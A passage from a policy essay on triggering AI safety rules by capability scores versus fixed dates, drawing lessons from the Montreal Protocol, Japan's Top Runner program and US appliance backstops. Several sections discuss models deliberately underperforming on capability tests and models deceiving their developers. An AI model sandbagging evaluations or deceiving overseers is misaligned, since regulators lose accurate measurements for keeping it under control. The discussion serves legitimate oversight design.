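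Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a score doesn't have to be exact, only better than a guessed date. A comparison with ptd's proposed threshold of 205 shows how much error they can afford. The best public model is 31 points below it, and a date based on the current trend assumes 14 points a year. If the real pace is *r* points a year, the date will be wrong by the difference between 31/14 and 31/*r* years. Misreading the score by *e* points moves the trigger by *e*/*r* years. The two errors are equal when

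e = 31 × |r/14 − 1|

If the pace of AI progress doubles, a scheduled date comes more than a year too late. A capability score would trigger the rule that late only if it were 31 points too low, an error as large as mistaking Claude Fable 5.2 for Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. If the pace halves, the date comes too early, and the score would have to be 15.5 points too high to trigger the rule as early. The current measurement error at the frontier is about three points, so the score is a better trigger than the date unless the forecast of the pace is accurate to within about 10%.

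A score's advantage over a date shrinks as models approach the threshold. When only seven points remain, a 20% forecasting error amounts to 1.4 points, which is well within the ECI's error. A date can therefore be as good as a score for the next six months, but probably not for the next several years.

Choosing the wrong threshold could be a larger error than misreading the score, because ptd's threshold of 205 depends heavily on a guess about how fast danger grows. But a legislature that converted 205 into a date would repeat any error in that guess, so the risk of a wrong threshold isn't a reason to prefer a date.

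The calculation is less reassuring if a model deliberately underperforms. Testers can reduce random error by repeating a test, but if the model holds back on every run, averaging the runs makes a score that is too low look more precise. Nobody knows how far a highly capable model could lower its score without being detected.

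## Rules that combine dates, measurements and review

A legislature can tie a stricter standard to a capability score and also set a backstop date when the standard tightens whatever the score. A developer then gains less if its model underperforms on the test. The legislature can also let experts bring the date forward if the danger turns out to be closer than expected. Governments have already combined dates, measurements and later judgment in rules for refrigerants, televisions and light bulbs.

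### A treaty that overtook its own schedule

Refrigerators, spray cans and foam factories once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to hold their use of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. They would then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998.

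The treaty also requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can then change the schedule. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires them to try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

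Governments used the faster procedure twice in five years. The table shows how much CFC a developed country could use, as a share of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 schedule | After the London meeting, 1990 | After the Copenhagen meeting, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

New evidence was one reason for the change. In the weeks around the signing, research aircraft over Antarctica found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Another reason was that substitutes proved easier to find than companies had feared. Electronics makers learned to clean circuit boards with water-based products or to skip the cleaning.

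Industry's position changed too. DuPont, which had already developed substitutes, planned to stop making CFCs ahead of schedule, and Puller cites analysts who claim the company hoped to speed up regulation. The voting procedure let governments act on these changes without waiting for dozens of ratifications, though it didn't cause them.

Even so, the procedure would be slow compared with AI progress. The changes adopted in London on 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991 (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The Copenhagen changes took ten months and entered into force on 22 September 1993 (*Montreal Protocol Handbook*). At the recent rate, the best AI models would gain about 12 ECI points in ten months.

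### Targets taken from the best product

Japan began setting efficiency standards for appliances in about 1980, but officials seldom revised them and mostly negotiated them with industry, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*. In the late 1990s, Japan introduced a different way to keep them up to date, the Top Runner program. Officials find the most efficient product on the market, set the standard at that level plus the progress they expect, and give all manufacturers three to ten years to meet it, according to the official guide *Top Runner Program* (2015).

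ECCJ, Japan's energy conservation center, reported that the average new television with a picture tube used 25.7% less electricity in 2003 than in 1997, when officials had expected a cut of 16.4%. Across 13 product groups, efficiency improved by 48% instead of the expected 35%, according to the appliance information site bigEE. But companies would also have beaten their targets easily if they had kept their best technology off the market until officials set those targets.

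Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, found signs of this in data on 854 television models. The efficiency of the best new full-HD sets jumped around February 2009, when officials effectively settled the 2012 target. Sets with lower resolution showed no such jump.

The researchers then simulated a target 10% stricter than the real one. It would have cost the makers of the most efficient sets an average of about $6 million a year in one representative product group and $19 million in another. Their profits fell slightly even when only their rivals had to meet the stricter target, because the rivals then sold efficient sets that competed directly with theirs. So Puller's idea that a leading company might welcome strict rules because they raise its rivals' costs didn't hold for televisions.

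Some features of the program do weaken the motive to hold back. A company can't keep the target low if a competitor shows a better product. Officials also add expected progress to the best result. For small air conditioners, they set the 2010 target 3 to 4% above the best model of 2005 (IEA, *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*). Compliance depends on a company's sales-weighted average, so selling an efficient model lets it sell more inefficient ones. Products that meet the standard also get a label that customers can see (*Japan’s Top Runner Programme*).

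The television data suggest that this isn't always enough. Amano and Ohashi mention "golden carrot" schemes, which pay a large reward to the company with the most efficient product. In the early 1990s, for example, a group of US utilities offered $30 million for a better refrigerator, and Whirlpool won. A prize can compensate the winner for the stricter target that follows, but someone has to fund the prize.

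### Reviews that can only tighten

US appliance law requires the Department of Energy to review each product's standard at least every six years and either propose a stricter one or explain why the current one is adequate. The department may not weaken an existing standard.

Just before President Clinton left office in January 2001, the department published a standard that raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to replace this with a 20% increase, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the ban prevented the department from weakening a standard it had already published. The 30% increase took effect in 2006. By contrast, the mid-term review of the 2012 fuel economy plan could loosen the standards as easily as tighten them.

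The ban doesn't bind Congress, which overturned several of the Biden administration's appliance rules in May 2025. It also doesn't make the department finish its reviews on time, and the department has missed many deadlines. A ban on weakening may also make officials cautious, since they can't easily correct a standard that turns out to be too strict.

### The light-bulb backstop

When Congress legislated on light bulbs in 2007, it anticipated that the Department of Energy might miss its deadlines. *U.S. Department of Energy Finalizes Rules to Impose Stringent Efficiency Standard*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that Congress added a backstop to prod the department into acting. The department had to begin a review by 2014 and, if it decided that the standards for traditional bulbs needed tightening, publish a final rule by 1 January 2017. If it failed to complete the review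 as directed, or if its rule saved too little energy, then from 1 January 2020 it had to ban bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens (units of light) per watt. A traditional bulb gives about 15 lumens per watt, and an LED usually gives 80 or more.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) reports that Congress barred the department from spending money on standards for traditional bulbs from 2011 until May 2017, so it couldn't do the analysis that Congress had ordered. In September 2019, under President Trump, the department announced that the backstop didn't apply. It argued that it hadn't missed the 2017 deadline for publishing a rule, because the deadline applied only if it had first decided that the standards needed tightening, and it hadn't yet decided. That December, it decided that the standards didn't need tightening.

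Fifteen states sued, as did environmental, consumer and tenant groups, but the court paused the case in 2021 before ruling. In May 2022, under President Biden, the department concluded that it had failed to complete the review and that the backstop did apply. The requirement took effect that July, two and a half years late. The department adopted stricter standards in April 2024, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Light Bulbs*.

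The backstop was weak because its trigger depended on whether the department had failed to do its job, which the department itself judged first. Congress could instead have banned the sale of bulbs below 45 lumens per watt after 1 January 2020 unless a stricter rule was already in force. Officials would have had much less to interpret, and the energy secretary wouldn't have needed to impose the ban.

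### Who can grant relief, and at what price

The 1970 Clean Air Act's one-year suspension is one of several kinds of safety valve. The table compares it with others.

| Safety valve | Who decides | What they need to find | How long it lasts | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act suspension, 1970 | Head of the EPA | Good-faith effort, no available technology, public interest | One year | Interim limits |
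| Essential uses of CFCs | Member countries | The use is essential and has no practical substitute | Set when they approve it | A limited quantity |
| Penalties for diesel engines | EPA | Some manufacturer is likely to miss a new limit | Set by the EPA | A payment per engine that rises over time |
| Cellulosic biofuel waiver | EPA | Expected production is too low | One year at a time | Credits at about $1 a gallon |
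| Competitor clauses in AI companies' policies | The company itself | A rival went ahead without comparable safeguards | No fixed limit | No payment |

A company can abuse a valve most easily when its own lack of effort helps to prove that it needs relief. If nobody builds a biofuel plant, expected production falls and so does the requirement. A company can also claim good faith fairly easily, because officials have trouble telling whether it failed because the research was difficult or because it made only a half-hearted attempt.

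The diesel penalty handles this better in principle, because officials don't have to judge how hard a company tried. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set the penalty high enough to remove a late company's advantage over competitors that complied, and must increase the penalty over time.

After the CFC phase-out, an exemption let countries approve CFCs for particular uses, such as asthma inhalers, while companies developed replacements, without allowing CFCs in hairspray again. An AI law could similarly let a developer study an otherwise forbidden model in an isolated data center, though inspectors would have to make sure the developer wasn't using the model to build a stronger one.

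### An illustrative AI rule

These experiences suggest how a combined rule for AI might work. It needs a requirement that a legislature can tighten in known steps. For example, a developer's safeguards could have to stop a minimum share of a government team's attempts to get the developer's model to carry out serious cyberattacks.

| Attempts the safeguards must stop | Begins when the developer's best model reaches | Or on | Tests needed, with no failures |
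|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Any score, for frontier developers | The law's start date | 29 |
| 99% | 190 on the ECI | 1 January 2029 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 205 on the ECI | 1 January 2030 | 2,995 |

The last column shows how many attempts in a row the safeguards must stop. If they let through one attempt in 100 on average, their chance of stopping 299 in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A developer whose safeguards fall short of the standard would therefore pass less than one time in 20. Each step requires about ten times as many tests as the last. The attempts also have to differ, because repeating one trick 3,000 times would show little about whether the safeguards can stop others.

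The capability threshold uses a fixed version of the index and applies even to models that a developer uses only internally. It is based on the top of the score's error range, so a model that scores 202, give or take three points, would count as having reached 205. At the recent rate of progress, this would trigger the threshold about two and a half months earlier.

Each step begins at the threshold or on the backstop date, whichever comes first. The statute imposes the duty directly, without requiring an official to declare that anyone has failed, to avoid the problem with the light-bulb law. Competitors and members of the public can ask a court to enforce the duty.

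The safety valve applies only to the dates, so a developer gets no relief once a model reaches the threshold. If 1 January 2030 arrives before a developer's models reach 205, the developer can ask an independent panel for a six-month extension, and then for a second. It has to publish its failed test results and pay a share of its AI revenue to developers that have complied. That share doubles for the second extension.

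The regulator can tighten the rule on 30 days' notice by lowering a threshold or bringing a date forward, much as the agency in Amodei's outline could lengthen the waiting period. The change lapses after six months unless the expert panel confirms the evidence for it. It must apply to every developer at the same level of capability, so that officials can't use it to punish a single company. It must also be based on signs of danger, such as accidents or new abilities. If it were based on the best safeguard anyone had shown, developers would have the same reason to hide good results that Japan's television makers had.

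Loosening the rule takes longer. The regulator can't lower the required percentages. It can postpone a future date by up to a year, but only after a year of public review and with the panel's agreement. It can also replace a faulty test if the panel finds the new one at least as demanding. Congress can still repeal the whole rule.

### Fast progress, slow progress

The best public model scored 174 in November 2026, and the table shows when each step would begin at three rates of progress.

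| ECI points per year | 99% requirement begins | 99.9% requirement begins |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (twice the trend) | June 2027, at the threshold | End of 2027, at the threshold |
| 14 (the trend) | Start of 2028, at the threshold | Early 2029, at the threshold |
| 7 (half the trend) | 1 January 2029, on the date | 1 January 2030, on the date |

If progress is fast, the dates have no effect. A rule with only the 2030 date would start two years after models reached 205, and the best models would by then score about 260. But developers would have little more than six months between the two steps to cut their safeguards' failures by 90%. Some would probably miss the standard and have to stop. Congress would also have to pass the law by mid-2027 to have it in place for the 99% step, which is very unlikely if an enforceable rule takes four to six years.

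If progress is slow, the dates determine when each requirement begins. The 99% requirement begins about seven weeks before models reach 190, which hardly matters. The 99.9% requirement begins 15 months before they reach 205, so developers may spend heavily on a safeguard they don't need yet. By 2028, however, the regulator could see that scores were rising slowly and begin the year-long review needed to postpone the 2030 date. The slow process for loosening requirements works best in this case because slow progress leaves time to use it.

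### If nobody has invented the safeguard

Every technology-forcing rule has to specify what happens if the deadline arrives before the technology exists. Under this rule, that depends on which trigger came first.

If the date has arrived but models are still below the level that worried Congress, the rule allows a developer to delay the safeguard for up to a year, with a penalty, because waiting is less dangerous below that level. After that year, a developer without the safeguard can keep using its existing models but can't train better ones.

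If a model has reached 205, the developer can't use it or train a stronger one until its safeguards pass the test. The developer can keep selling weaker models that meet the 99% requirement. Some proposals for an AI treaty include a similar rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one that would forbid development above an unacceptable level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available".

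A stop of this kind is more believable than the threat to close the car industry in the 1970s, because an AI company whose existing models stay on sale still has revenue and customers. The first developer to pass the test would be the only one allowed to sell a stronger model, which gives developers a strong reason both to do the research, even if nobody else does, and to cheat on the test.

The stop could still last for years if the problem is very hard. Developers, their investors and customers waiting for better models would press Congress to lift it, perhaps arguing in good faith that 99.9% was an arbitrary number. The rule can't prevent Congress from lifting the stop, but it does require a public vote.

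The safeguard may also exist but not help. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempted cyberattacks may do nothing about a model that deceives its developer. A legislature could add a requirement to address such deception only if someone devised a test for it. Until then, it could limit inputs such as the computing power used for research, as Lifland and colleagues suggest doing before the government is ready to cap risk directly.

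### Complexity and inherited weaknesses

The illustrative rule has a test, an index, two dates, a panel, a valve and separate procedures for tightening and loosening. Lawyers could dispute each part. The light-bulb backstop was a single conditional clause, yet it produced years of argument. A legislature that wanted a simpler rule could drop the valve that applies to the dates and choose later dates, or drop the power to tighten quickly and accept more risk.

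Each part also keeps its own weaknesses. Models may underperform on the index, companies may lobby against the dates, and officials may misuse the power to tighten. But combining the parts provides some protection. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers hold their models' scores below a threshold the models should have reached, and a 40% chance that lobbying removes the date. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 12%.

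The date and the threshold aren't fully independent, though, because Congress can repeal both in one vote. Either one could also trigger the rule too early. Because the regulator can tighten more easily than it can loosen, mistakes that make the rule too strict would last longer than mistakes that make it too lenient. That seems acceptable if the mistake costs some revenue and the danger is a catastrophe, but it is harder to defend if a badly designed test delays a useful medical model for years.

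### Developers abroad

A US law doesn't bind a developer in China that sells nothing in the United States. If American companies stopped at 205 and Chinese ones didn't, the most capable models would eventually come from companies that the rule doesn't cover.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) takes the safety case for slowing down as given and argues that the US has room to do so. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company may have 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the US could run about nine times as many of them. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power or if limits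 on chip exports failed.

Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Both arguments are reasons to think the US could hold a short stop without much danger of falling behind, but they are weaker for a stop lasting years. They also concern American power more than safety, since a Chinese model above 205 with poor safeguards could still do serious harm.

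The Montreal Protocol affected non-members through trade. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could still trade if it proved it was following the rules. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply, and a fund helped pay for the change. Japan's Top Runner targets also apply to foreign manufacturers that sell there (IEA, *Top Runner Programme*).

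An AI law could require foreign models to pass the same tests as US models before anyone sells them in the US, and the government could allow chip sales only to countries whose developers comply. These measures would do little about models that people can download freely, or about a foreign government using its own model.

A treaty would cover more developers, but countries would first have to agree on how much training compute triggers its limits. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. One proposal would have governments meet every year to revise the threshold, much as the Montreal Protocol's members revise their schedule.

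Countries would also need a way to catch cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no similar trace in the air, so an AI treaty would probably need inspectors in data centers and reliable records of who owns the chips.
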